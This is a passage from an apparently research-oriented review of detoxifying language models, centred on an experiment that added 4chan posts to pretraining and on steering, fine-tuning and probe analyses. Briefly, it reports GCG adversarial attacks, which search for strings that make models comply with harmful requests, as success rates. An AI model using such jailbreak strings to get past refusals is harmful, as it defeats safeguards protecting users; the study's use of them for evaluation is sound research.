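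Knowledge tests and perplexity can favor different detoxification methods. On the Llama model, LocUS reduced toxicity from 0.132 to 0.020 and left accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test, unchanged, but perplexity rose from 9.4 to 14.3. The simpler mean-difference method reached a toxicity of 0.028 with a perplexity of 11.2. LocUS looks better if capability is measured by MMLU, but its higher perplexity is a reason to prefer the simpler method.

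### Low scores through avoidance

A model can lower its toxicity score by avoiding words or mentions of groups that a toxicity classifier associates with abuse. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested for this by measuring the perplexity of detoxified GPT-2 models on harmless tweets. One method, PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations during generation, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

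Stronger detoxification widened the gap. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. With another method, GeDi, at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled data. Annotators often misjudge African-American English as toxic, and many truly toxic comments are aimed at minorities, so a classifier learns to associate the dialect and the names of minority groups with toxicity.

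The classifier's errors also matter more as a model becomes less toxic. For example, a classifier might catch 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. If 20% of a model's output is toxic, the classifier flags 17.6% of the output, and about one flag in eleven is wrong. If only 1% is toxic, it flags 2.8%, and about seven flags in ten are wrong. Further reductions in the score may then come mostly from the model avoiding harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

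Welbl and colleagues found that, after strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. With the most strictly filtered model, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Perspective also rated this model's continuations as toxic more often after prompts in African-American English than after prompts in White-aligned English, but human raters found no such gap.

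A fair comparison between a filtered and an exposed model would therefore include loss on harmless text by and about minorities, and human ratings, at least where both models' toxicity scores are low. Longer samples also help because, as Welbl and colleagues note, the usual cut-off after 20 tokens can leave a word fragment such as "ass" at the end, which the classifier rates as toxic.

### When the steering data and the test data overlap

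A steering direction reflects every difference between the toxic and non-toxic examples used to compute it. If the toxic examples are shorter, or mention certain groups more often, the direction will partly represent length or those groups. Test prompts from the same collection probably share these differences. Steering may then lower the toxicity score on those prompts by changing something other than toxicity, and the effect may not carry over to other text.

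The simplest precaution is to compute a steering vector on one set of examples and test it on another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses 250 examples to compute a vector and 500 others to test it. This prevents the vector from fitting the test examples, but both sets come from the same source and share its quirks. Tallini and colleagues also choose the steering strength on separate validation data, because trying many strengths on the test prompts and reporting the best would overstate how well the method works.

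A test on a different dataset from the one used to detoxify the model is stronger evidence. *CausalDetox* (2026) reports that a vector computed from ToxiGen also reduced toxicity on Implicit Hate, a separate hate speech dataset. Shao and colleagues tested their models on categories of toxicity left out of the training data.

Li and colleagues fitted their probes on ToxiGen and also tested steering on ToxiGen prompts, and they don't state which data they used to find the steering directions. Their results on RealToxicityPrompts are therefore safer evidence that the benefit of pretraining on 4chan data extends beyond one dataset.

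Using one classifier both to guide detoxification and to score the result can cause the same problem. Saglam and Kalogerias optimised their method, TIDE, against Perspective's scores. When they scored its output with a different classifier, Detoxify, TIDE still produced less toxic text than competing methods at similar perplexity.

### What replaces Perspective

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests in February and offers no direct help with migration. Several 2026 studies use Detoxify, an open classifier that researchers can run locally. Shao and colleagues graded their models with it, and *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) used it to score continuations of RealToxicityPrompts and a multilingual counterpart. Sepahvand and colleagues still used Perspective.

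Detoxify is accessible, but the validity of its scores remains a problem. According to Hartmann and colleagues, its training data came from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name. Open-weight models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users define harm in a prompt, so two studies that use the same model may measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers alongside them. They also released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed reference for comparison with older work.

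Scores from different classifiers, or from different versions of the same classifier, should not appear in the same ranking. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used the then-current version of Perspective to rescore the stored output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark. The fraction of output scored as toxic changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. They advise researchers to publish the text their models generate so that others can rescore it all with a single classifier. After Perspective closes, this will be the only way to compare new models with old ones fairly.

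### Toxic wording and harmful compliance

Many later studies of harmful pretraining data measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, not whether its language is toxic. Their usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful requests the model complies with / harmful requests made

This rate and the toxicity score can give opposite results, because polite instructions for making poison raise only the rate, while a refusal that insults the user raises only the toxicity score.

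Li and colleagues found a large difference in toxicity between the exposed model and the model trained on clean data, but almost no difference in compliance with harmful prompts. Before any steering, the exposed model's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts was 46, compared with 31 for the clean model. Li and colleagues then attacked both models on 200 harmful prompts using GCG, which searches for strings of text that make a model comply. The attack succeeded 82% of the time on the exposed model and 80% on the clean one.

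Some scoring rules for the attack success rate would count a model as safe when it fails to help only because it lacks the knowledge or cannot follow instructions. The rate also depends on what counts as compliance, since a model may agree to a request and then give useless advice. A lower attack success rate after a change to the pretraining data is therefore only indirect evidence about toxic language.

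## The experiment that added 4chan posts to pretraining

Li and colleagues published their experiment in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. It is the main evidence for the exposure argument because it varied the share of toxic text in pretraining and then gave the resulting models the same treatments. In most comparisons, the exposed model ended up less toxic than the clean one. The size of the difference depends heavily on the treatment, the test prompts and how much loss of capability a developer will accept.

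### Design

Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch on six mixtures of text. Each mixture contained the same amount of C4, and five also contained posts from 4chan, an anonymous and loosely moderated forum, in shares of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. The posts came from a published collection covering three and a half years of the forum's "politically incorrect" board. The smallest mixture had 20.1 billion tokens and the largest 25.7 billion. They trained the model twice on each mixture, with different random seeds.

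The totals don't exactly fit either reading of the percentages. The largest mixture would contain 26.8 billion tokens if 4chan posts made up a quarter of it, or 25.1 billion if they amounted to a quarter of the C4 text. On either reading, the 10% model was trained on roughly two billion tokens of 4chan posts.

The experiment holds the C4 text constant, so an exposed model can't do worse merely because it saw less ordinary text. But more exposure also means more training. Even the clean model sees a little toxic text, because C4 contains some.

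To measure toxicity, Li and colleagues took 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, had the models continue them, and scored the continuations from 0 to 100 with Perspective. They don't state how many continuations they sampled per prompt, or whether the published figure is an average score or a share above some threshold, so the numbers are useful only for comparisons within the experiment. To measure any decline in capability, they computed the models' cross-entropy loss on part of OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training corpus.

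### The models before treatment

Without detoxification, pretraining on 4chan posts made the models more toxic. The model with 10% 4chan data scored 20% higher than the clean model on ToxiGen and 48% higher on RealToxicityPrompts.

General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, the clean model answered 31.2% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose slightly with each increase in the share of 4chan data, reaching 32.8% at a 20% share, then dropped to 31.4% at 25%. For this test, Li and colleagues compared checkpoints trained on the same total number of tokens, so the exposed models did no worse despite having seen less C4. Average accuracy on eight other benchmarks was 51% or 52% for every mixture.

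These tests cover only the untreated models, so loss is the only evidence of how much prompting, steering or fine-tuning harmed the models.

### Prompting and steering

The main comparison is between the clean model and the 10% model:

| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10%: ToxiGen | 10%: RealToxicityPrompts | 10%: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
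| Prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The prompt was a short instruction that began "Ensure all outputs are respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content". It barely changed the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts but nearly halved the exposed model's. With the instruction, the exposed model was less toxic than the clean one on both sets of prompts. Both models had a loss of 2.62, so the comparison needs no adjustment for capability. This is good evidence that exposure makes detoxification easier, though it comes from a single wording of the instruction. The result is also a little surprising, because these base models had not been trained to follow instructions.

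The experiment used ITI to steer every model at the same three strengths. At each strength, the exposed model was less toxic than the clean one on both sets of prompts. On ToxiGen, the difference was large enough that the exposed model was less toxic with weak steering (16.25) than the clean model was with strong steering.

But steering at the same strength also damaged the exposed model more. Medium steering raised its loss by 0.23, compared with 0.12 for the clean model, and strong steering raised it by 0.61, compared with 0.28. Strong steering therefore raised perplexity by 84% in the exposed model and 32% in the clean model. This counts against the argument that a more distinct direction for toxicity lets a developer steer more strongly with fewer side effects, but it doesn't refute it, because the same ITI setting may have shifted the exposed model's activations further.

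Li and colleagues also say they reached a new low in toxicity without harming downstream performance. The lowest scores in the table, 2.63 and 7.11, belong to the model whose loss had risen to 3.23, and Li and colleagues report no benchmark results for it after steering. Text from a model this damaged may score low partly because it has little content of any kind.

### The low point at 10%

To find the best amount of toxic text, Li and colleagues plotted toxicity on ToxiGen after steering against the share of 4chan posts in the pretraining data. At all three steering strengths, toxicity fell as the share rose to 10%, then climbed again but stayed below the clean model's level. They suggest that the best share depends on the size of the model and the corpus.

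The plot compares models at equal steering strength. If steering reduces capability more in models trained on more 4chan data, as it did at 10%, the best share of 4chan data could be different when models are compared at equal capability loss. The researchers also used this plot to choose the 10% model for the main comparison. Choosing the best of five exposed models on ToxiGen probably makes its ToxiGen results look somewhat better than they should, but it can't explain a 20-point gap. It shouldn't affect the RealToxicityPrompts results much.

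### Steering at equal capability cost

No two steered models in the published figures have the same loss, so the table below includes estimates of how toxic each model would be at equal loss, made by linear interpolation between the published points. Asterisks mark these estimates, which do not appear in the paper.

| Loss | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 10% | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% |
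|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5* | 16.3 | 23.8* | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4* | 20.4 | 18.1* |
| 2.85 | 21.4* | 8.2 | 14.7* | 14.3 |
| 2.88 | 19.8 | 7.8* | 13.3 | 13.7* |

For example, a loss of 2.85 is 81% of the way from the clean model's loss under medium steering (2.72) to its loss under strong steering (2.88). Going the same fraction of the way between its RealToxicityPrompts toxicity scores, from 20.41 to 13.33, gives about 14.7.

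On ToxiGen, the exposed model is less than half as toxic as the clean one at a loss of 2.65, and its advantage remains large at every level of loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, its advantage is about 16% at a loss of 2.65 and 3% at 2.85, and the clean model is slightly ahead at 2.88. A developer who wanted only light steering would still prefer the exposed model on either set of prompts, but one willing to give up more capability would see almost no difference on RealToxicityPrompts.

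These estimates are rough. As loss rises, toxicity in both models falls steeply at first and then more slowly, so linear interpolation between two points slightly overestimates it. The clean model's toxicity at a loss of 2.85 is therefore probably a little under 14.7, which would narrow the gap further. But the exposed model started with a loss 0.02 higher. If we count only the loss that steering added, the clean model's toxicity is about 15.5 and the exposed model's advantage is a little over one point. Each mixture had two seeds and the published tables give no spread, so differences of this size could be chance.

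The ToxiGen results for steering may also be too favourable if the steering directions come from ToxiGen. Both models would benefit from this overlap, but the model exposed to 4chan posts could benefit more if its activations encode the dataset's peculiarities more clearly. The prompting, SFT and DPO results do not have this problem because none of these methods uses ToxiGen's labels.

Li and colleagues also tested both models with adversarial prompts for 200 harmful requests. After strong steering, the prompts succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the model exposed to 4chan posts, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors if the samples are independent.

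### Fine-tuning and preference optimization

Most developers rely on SFT and preference optimization more than on steering, so these results matter more for practice. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on several public instruction datasets, including collections of web-based questions and coding exercises. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferences between answers. They report results for shares of 4chan up to 20%:

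| Share of 4chan | SFT: ToxiGen | SFT: RealToxicityPrompts | SFT: loss | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

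SFT lowered the 10% model's toxicity on ToxiGen by 24% and the clean model's by 5%. But the 10% model started out much more toxic, so it ended only 1.65 points lower, at 37.62 against 39.27. On RealToxicityPrompts it ended 2.2 points lower. Its loss, however, was 0.03 higher than the clean model's. The steering results suggest that a clean model's toxicity could be reduced by roughly one to three points with the same increase in loss, so the benefit of exposure under SFT may be close to zero.

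DPO produced a much larger difference. The 10% model finished at 27.45 on ToxiGen, compared with 38.86 for the clean model, and at 13.02 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 29.67. Its loss was only 0.02 higher, far too little to explain gaps of 11 and 17 points. This is the strongest result in the experiment. The exposed model's advantage was large on both sets of prompts, whereas under steering it was large only on ToxiGen.

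It is also the hardest result to interpret. UltraFeedback is not a detoxification dataset, and training on it barely changed the clean model, yet the same training removed 72% of the exposed model's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts. The reason is unclear, and Li and colleagues don't examine what changed inside the models. They also don't make clear whether DPO started from the base models or the fine-tuned ones.

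A developer who wanted to detoxify the clean model would train it on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, as Lee and colleagues did with GPT-2 medium. The 4chan experiment didn't train the clean model this way, which limits what a developer can conclude from the comparison. With suitable pairs, the clean model might have caught up, or the exposed model might have improved even further.

### What besides toxicity could explain the results

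The exposed models' training data contained more abuse than the clean model's, but it also had more tokens, and the extra text came from one forum with its own slang, format and subject matter. The type of text is a more serious concern than the amount. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain much, because the untreated 10% model predicted web text slightly worse than the clean model despite training on two billion more tokens.

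The style of 4chan posts may explain only part of why the exposed model was easier to detoxify. A model that has seen billions of tokens from 4chan may learn the forum's style as something separate from ordinary web prose. A formal instruction at the start of the prompt, or DPO on polished answers, could then move the model away from that style and the abuse that goes with it, even if the model had no better general concept of toxicity. But leaving the 4chan style should only bring the model back to about the clean model's level of toxicity, and under prompting and DPO the exposed model went well below it. For style to explain the whole result, the model would also have to associate much of the abuse in C4 with 4chan.

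Researchers could separate these possibilities with a control that adds the same number of tokens from a forum with a similar style but little abuse, or one that adds toxic text from many sources. Li and colleagues ran neither, so it remains uncertain whether the benefit extends to the toxicity in ordinary web corpora, where it is spread across many sites and often appears within otherwise harmless pages.

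In the 4chan experiment, the share of toxic data, the amount of it and the total amount of training all increased together. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) controlled these factors more tightly in *No Safe Dose*, an experiment on image generators. They trained every model in their main comparison for 100,000 steps, so that a larger share of unsafe images did not mean more training. They also placed the same 96,000 unsafe images in one corpus of about eight million images and another of one million. The model trained on the larger corpus produced unsafe images 20.6% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the model trained on the smaller one, which suggests that the share of unsafe data matters more than the count. They did not test whether exposed models are easier to make safe afterwards, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the exposure argument.

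They also scored all images with four independent classifiers and required all four to rank the models in the same order. Li and colleagues used only Perspective, without human ratings. On ToxiGen, where steering helped most, a steered model could have switched from open abuse to slur-free hostility that Perspective misses. Rescoring the continuations with a second classifier would be an easy way to check.

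The experiment used only one model size, so it doesn't establish whether adding toxic text would help a larger model more or less. A larger model might learn a distinct concept of toxicity from the little abuse that survives filtering, so adding more would help less. But it might also make better use of the additional examples.

### Whether the answer is definitive

Li and colleagues say in their introduction that their results give a "definitive answer" to the question of whether to filter toxic data. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they call the work a case study and describe the choice of pretraining data as an empirical question, and in their lay summary, where they say only that some toxic data can make harmful output easier to reduce.

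The experiment shows that a model with cleaner pretraining data is not necessarily less toxic after post-training. It does not settle whether developers should stop filtering, because it did not compare a filtered web corpus with the same corpus unfiltered. The closest case is the model trained with 5% 4chan data. Under DPO, its improvement over the clean model was 43% of the 10% model's improvement on ToxiGen and 59% on RealToxicityPrompts, so exposure may help even well below the best share. However, adding 5% concentrated 4chan posts is different from keeping the few percent of web pages that a toxicity filter would remove.

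### Replications and responses

Searches up to early December 2026 found no replication, public peer reviews or detailed critique of the experiment. The lack of a replication is notable because the models are small, and each training run took less than 12 hours on 16 GPUs.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran the closest related test in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took a partly trained Olmo model of similar size and made several copies that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy finished on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which combined harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers with critiques and revisions. All the copies then received identical SFT, followed by DPO on UltraFeedback, the dataset used in the 4chan experiment.

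After SFT, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. This supports a premise of the exposure argument, that pretraining text can change how a model responds to the same post-training, even when the models look alike beforehand. But safety text with critiques is very different from unannotated abuse, and Lu and colleagues measured refusals, not toxic language. Their results also make UltraFeedback's large effect on toxicity in the 4chan experiment look more puzzling, since the same data made their models refuse harmful requests less often.

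Other researchers cite the 4chan experiment without repeating it, and sometimes claim it showed more than it did. *Alignment Pretraining* describes it as consistent with its own findings, which concern text about how AI systems behave. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite it as evidence that removing undesired content can make it harder to get a model to refuse correctly, but Li and colleagues did not measure refusals. Rathi and Radford found the opposite when they filtered medical text out of pretraining, as the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

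The most substantial response is in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study that removed text related to biological threats from pretraining. It cites the 4chan experiment and another study for the finding that filtered models were sometimes less robust to attacks after safety fine-tuning. But the attack test in the 4chan experiment used steering and no fine-tuning, and the difference it found, between 46% and 38.5%, is uncertain.

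O'Brien and colleagues then narrow the hypothesis. They suspect that exposure to toxic text can help developers control tendencies such as writing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests, because these do not require precise knowledge. They do not expect it to help with dangerous scientific facts, which a model learns from a few documents and may never learn if developers remove those documents.

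## Separable and entangled representations of toxicity

Li and colleagues argue that exposure to toxic text gives toxicity a more distinct direction in a model's activations, along which a developer can steer with less damage. This explanation involves three properties. Toxicity is separable if a linear probe can tell toxic from non-toxic text. It has low entanglement if its direction overlaps little with those of other concepts. It is controllable if moving the activations along its direction makes the output less toxic and changes little else. In the 4chan experiment, Li and colleagues tested controllability by steering the models, but measured separability in only two of the mixtures and entanglement in none. The evidence on entanglement comes from a toy model.

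### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model's activations consist of just two numbers. Toxic language adds (1, 0) to them, and political subject matter adds (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between them is their dot product, 0.8, which is a large overlap. A probe that computes 0.6 times the first number minus 0.8 times the second nevertheless separates toxic from non-toxic text perfectly:

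| Text | Activations | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither toxic nor political | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Toxic only | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Political only | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
| Toxic and political | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.6 |

The probe works because it measures along a line that politics doesn't affect, so its high accuracy doesn't show that toxicity and politics have separate directions.

Steering is harder. Suppose the model's later layers measure each concept by projecting the activations onto its direction. Subtracting (1, 0) then lowers the toxicity reading by 1 and the politics reading by 0.8. A developer could avoid changing the politics reading by moving along the probe's direction, which is at right angles to politics. But if a third concept, such as humour, lies along (0, 1), this move changes the humour reading by 0.8. With three different directions in a plane, no move can lower the toxicity reading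 without changing at least one of the other two.

Control can also fail without overlap. If the later layers did not use the first number to compute the next word, subtracting (1, 0) would not change the output, even though the probe would still score 100%.

### Superposition

A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained to compress a list of feature values and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually active gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon. Rarely active features seldom occur together,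 so letting them overlap adds little error to the reconstruction.

The same reasoning suggests why exposure might help. Overlap with a feature disturbs more training examples when that feature is frequent. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), frequent and important features therefore tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones share directions. If toxic text is rare in a filtered corpus, toxicity should share directions with other concepts.

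But frequency isn't the only influence. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that calculations of this kind describe the best possible arrangement, which training may not reach. It also reports that the initial parameter values or regularization can make single neurons respond to several features even when there is room to give each feature its own dimension.

### The toy experiment

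Li and colleagues tested the effect of frequency on a tiny transformer trained on data from three cyclic Markov chains, processes that choose each symbol based on the one before. All three chains loop through the same four symbols, but by different rules. Each chain can produce four distinct sequences, and each of the 12 sequences counts as one feature. The transformer's residual stream, the vector of activations that runs through all its layers, has only four dimensions, so the 12 features have to overlap.

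They made one chain rarer than the other two, varied how rare it was, and trained ten models on each version of the data. To find a direction for each feature, they fitted probes. The entanglement of feature i is then its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = the maximum of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. The measure ignores the sign of the overlap, which makes sense for steering because negative overlaps also cause side effects. For example, if toxicity had a cosine of −0.8 with politeness, pushing the activations away from toxicity would also make the text much more polite.

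In the trained models, features of the common chains had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Features of the rare chain were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards that level as the chain became more common. This is the clearest evidence for the first step of the exposure argument, because the researchers directly controlled how common the chain was.

But the rare features' entanglement only fell to the level of the common ones, so the result gives no reason to expect that toxicity would become less entangled than an ordinary concept, or that the benefit would peak when 4chan posts make up a tenth of the data. The toy features also never occur together, since each training sequence comes from one chain, while toxic language can accompany almost any subject. Li and colleagues didn't steer the toy models, so the experiment doesn't show that lower entanglement made them easier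 to control.

### How low entanglement can go

When there are more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable, and the Welch bound gives a lower bound on it. The dot products of N unit vectors in M dimensions form an N × N matrix.

1. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself, so the diagonal of the table adds up to N. The table's eigenvalues have the same sum.
2. Because the directions lie in M dimensions, at most M eigenvalues differ from zero. If M numbers add up to N, their squares add up to at least N²/M.
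3. The squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries of the table. The diagonal accounts for N of this sum, so the squared cosines between different directions add up to at least N²/M − N.
4. The table has N(N − 1) entries off the diagonal, so the average squared cosine is at least (N − M) / ((N − 1)M).

The square root of this last quantity is a lower limit on the root mean square of the cosines, and therefore also on the largest one:

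largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

For 12 features and four dimensions, the limit is √(8/44), or about 0.43.

Li and colleagues correctly state that the average entanglement of the 12 features is at least 0.43, but their derivation doesn't quite establish this, because a minimum for the largest overlap is not a minimum for the average. If one pair of directions nearly coincided, the largest overlap would be close to 1 however far apart the rest were. The minimum for the average can be derived from the individual pairs instead. The cosine between features i and j can't exceed either Eᵢ or Eⱼ, so its square is at most Eᵢ × Eⱼ, and summing this over all pairs gives the same minimum.

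In the best arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions, the largest overlap is 0.5, so no arrangement reaches 0.43. The toy models' average after training is 0.8, far above 0.5, so the shortage of dimensions can't fully account for their entanglement.

### Frequency in real models

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the effect of frequency in models trained on ordinary text. They studied about two dozen factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they fitted a linear transformation that approximates the model's step from the subject ("Miles Davis") to the object ("trumpet"). They then used it to edit the subject's representation so that the model would name a different object, such as "guitar". They call the success rate of these edits causality, and it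 measures how well the edits control the model's answer, not only whether a probe can find the information.

The edits worked better for relations whose subjects and objects appeared together more often in the pretraining data. In OLMo-7B, the correlation between this frequency and the edits' success was 0.82. Relations reached a causality above 90% once their subjects and objects had appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training, 2,000 times in that of the six-billion-parameter GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. Whether a model reached this number early or late in training made no difference. The larger models needed fewer examples, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

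These results support a link between frequency and control, but they are correlational because Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data. A model that lacks a linear representation may also still have the knowledge. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when given a few examples, even though edits succeeded only 44% of the time and each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average.

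If toxicity has a similar threshold, the clean model in the 4chan experiment may already have passed it. If 0.6% of C4 documents are toxic, as Welbl and colleagues found, and those documents are of average length, the clean model's 20.1 billion training tokens would include about 120 million from toxic documents. A count of two names appearing together isn't directly comparable with a broad attribute like toxicity. But the figures suggest that even the clean model was trained on enough common insults to represent them well, so more exposure may help mainly with rarer kinds of abuse.

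### Probes in Olmo-1B

To see whether exposure changes how a real model represents toxicity, Li and colleagues compared an Olmo-1B model trained only on C4 with one trained on the 25% mixture. They ran both on 8,960 ToxiGen texts that people had rated for toxicity and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They fitted a probe to each of the 384 heads in each model (24 layers of 16 heads), using four fifths of the texts, and tested it on the rest.

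On average, the probes were more accurate in the exposed model, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. The exposed model also had more heads with especially high accuracy. Li and colleagues consider these heads more important than the average because ITI alters only the most accurate heads, which were 30 of the 384 in their steering experiments. They chart the distribution but don't say how much more accurate the top 30 were.

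The interval is narrower than the evidence justifies, because the heads of one model are not independent samples. They come from the same training run, pass information to one another through the residual stream, and were tested by Li and colleagues on the same texts. A different random seed could slightly improve the toxicity probes for hundreds of heads at once. Testing whether exposure caused the difference requires comparing training runs, and there were only two for each mixture.

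In a second test, Li and colleagues examined which words the toxicity direction promotes. They fitted new probes to the residual stream, this time on comments from a Jigsaw dataset, and took the direction from the layer where the probe was most accurate. They then listed the 50 tokens whose output vectors were closest to it. By their count, about six were toxic in the clean model and 11 in the exposed one. If the tokens were independent draws, the difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors.

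The count also depends on which tokens are considered toxic. The clean model's list includes "fool" and "hate", and the exposed model's includes "stupid" and "worst". But both lists also contain names of groups ("Gay" in the first, "Jew" and "Jews" in the second), and most tokens on both have no obvious connection to abuse. The exposed model's direction may therefore partly represent the groups that 4chan users attack. Steering away from it could make the model avoid mentioning those groups, and a toxicity classifier might then score its output as less toxic.

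Neither test measures entanglement. According to the paper's abstract, toxicity has a "less entangled linear representation" in models trained on more toxic data, but the Olmo experiments show only that probes were slightly more accurate. As in the two-dimensional example, a probe can be accurate even when directions overlap heavily. Measuring entanglement would require directions for other concepts, and nobody has a complete list of those in a real model. Researchers could still compare the toxicity direction with those for a fixed set of concepts, such as anger, informality and the names of minority groups, and check whether the overlaps shrink as exposure to toxic text increases.

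Other results from the same experiment suggest that more separable representations of toxicity do not always make a model easier to control. When Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether ToxiGen texts were toxic, accuracy kept improving as the share of 4chan posts rose, but toxicity after steering was lowest at 10% and then rose again. The 25% model was therefore the best at recognizing toxic text but not the easiest to detoxify.

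### What toxicity probes detect

A probe's accuracy doesn't show what the probe responds to. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced this in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. They replaced parts of the network with a substitute built from sparse features, which are easier to interpret because each is active on only a few kinds of text. Then they calculated how much each feature contributed to the probe's score on a given prompt.

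Two features in the first layer carried most of the signal for toxicity. One responds to derogatory words about people's intelligence or sanity, and the other to strong expletives and slurs. Each was active in about half the prompts and greatly shifted the predicted score when active. The probe thus depends mostly on individual words that the model detects before combining them into a meaning.

The training data probably encouraged this. Palit and colleagues used pairs made up of a sentence and its detoxified rewrite. The subject stays the same, so the offensive wording is the most obvious difference for a probe to learn. ToxiGen contains very few slurs, so the probes that Li and colleagues fitted to attention heads must rely on other cues. But their word-list test used ordinary online comments, where open insults are common.

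A toxicity direction that mainly represents common insults, like the one Yang and colleagues built from a handful of swear words and friendly words, may need little exposure to toxic text. Exposure is more likely to make a difference for prejudice expressed without slurs, and steering did help the exposed model most on ToxiGen.

Palit and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the same features to choose its next word. They removed three sets of features from Gemma-2-2B and recorded the effect on the toxicity probe's average score and on the most likely next token:

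| Features removed | Probe score | Prompts whose next token changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% |
| Those that support only the probe | 41.3 | 0% |
| Those that support only the next token | 101.8 | 100% |
| Those that support both | 36.5 | 38% |

Much of what the probe detects therefore had no immediate effect on the output. A smaller Llama model showed the same split between features that support only the probe and features that support only the next token. Part of this result follows from the design, since Palit and colleagues sorted the features by what they support before removing them. They also looked only at the next token, which may have little to do with toxicity, and didn't measure whether longer continuations became less toxic. Features that support both the probe and the next token are probably the most useful for detoxification, and removing them changed the next token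 in more than a third of prompts.

There may also be no single toxicity direction. Wehner and Fritz trained ten toxicity probes on the same layer of Gemma-3-1B, each on a different sample of 500 texts. The average cosine similarity between pairs of probes was only 0.25. In a space with so many dimensions, many different directions separate the same texts about equally well. An entanglement measure based on probes could therefore change considerably with the choice of training examples, so a comparison between two models would need to average over several samples.

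### Detection without control

As the original ITI experiments suggested, even an accurate probe may point in a poor direction for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a continuous range of directions, given by

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, such as true and false answers. Σ describes how activations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much this variation changes the direction. A small λ gives a direction that avoids irrelevant variation, which helps detection, while a very large λ gives the plain difference between the averages. In the two-dimensional example, where all four kinds of text are equally common, the plain difference is (1, 0) and the adjusted direction is (0.6, −0.8), 53 degrees away.

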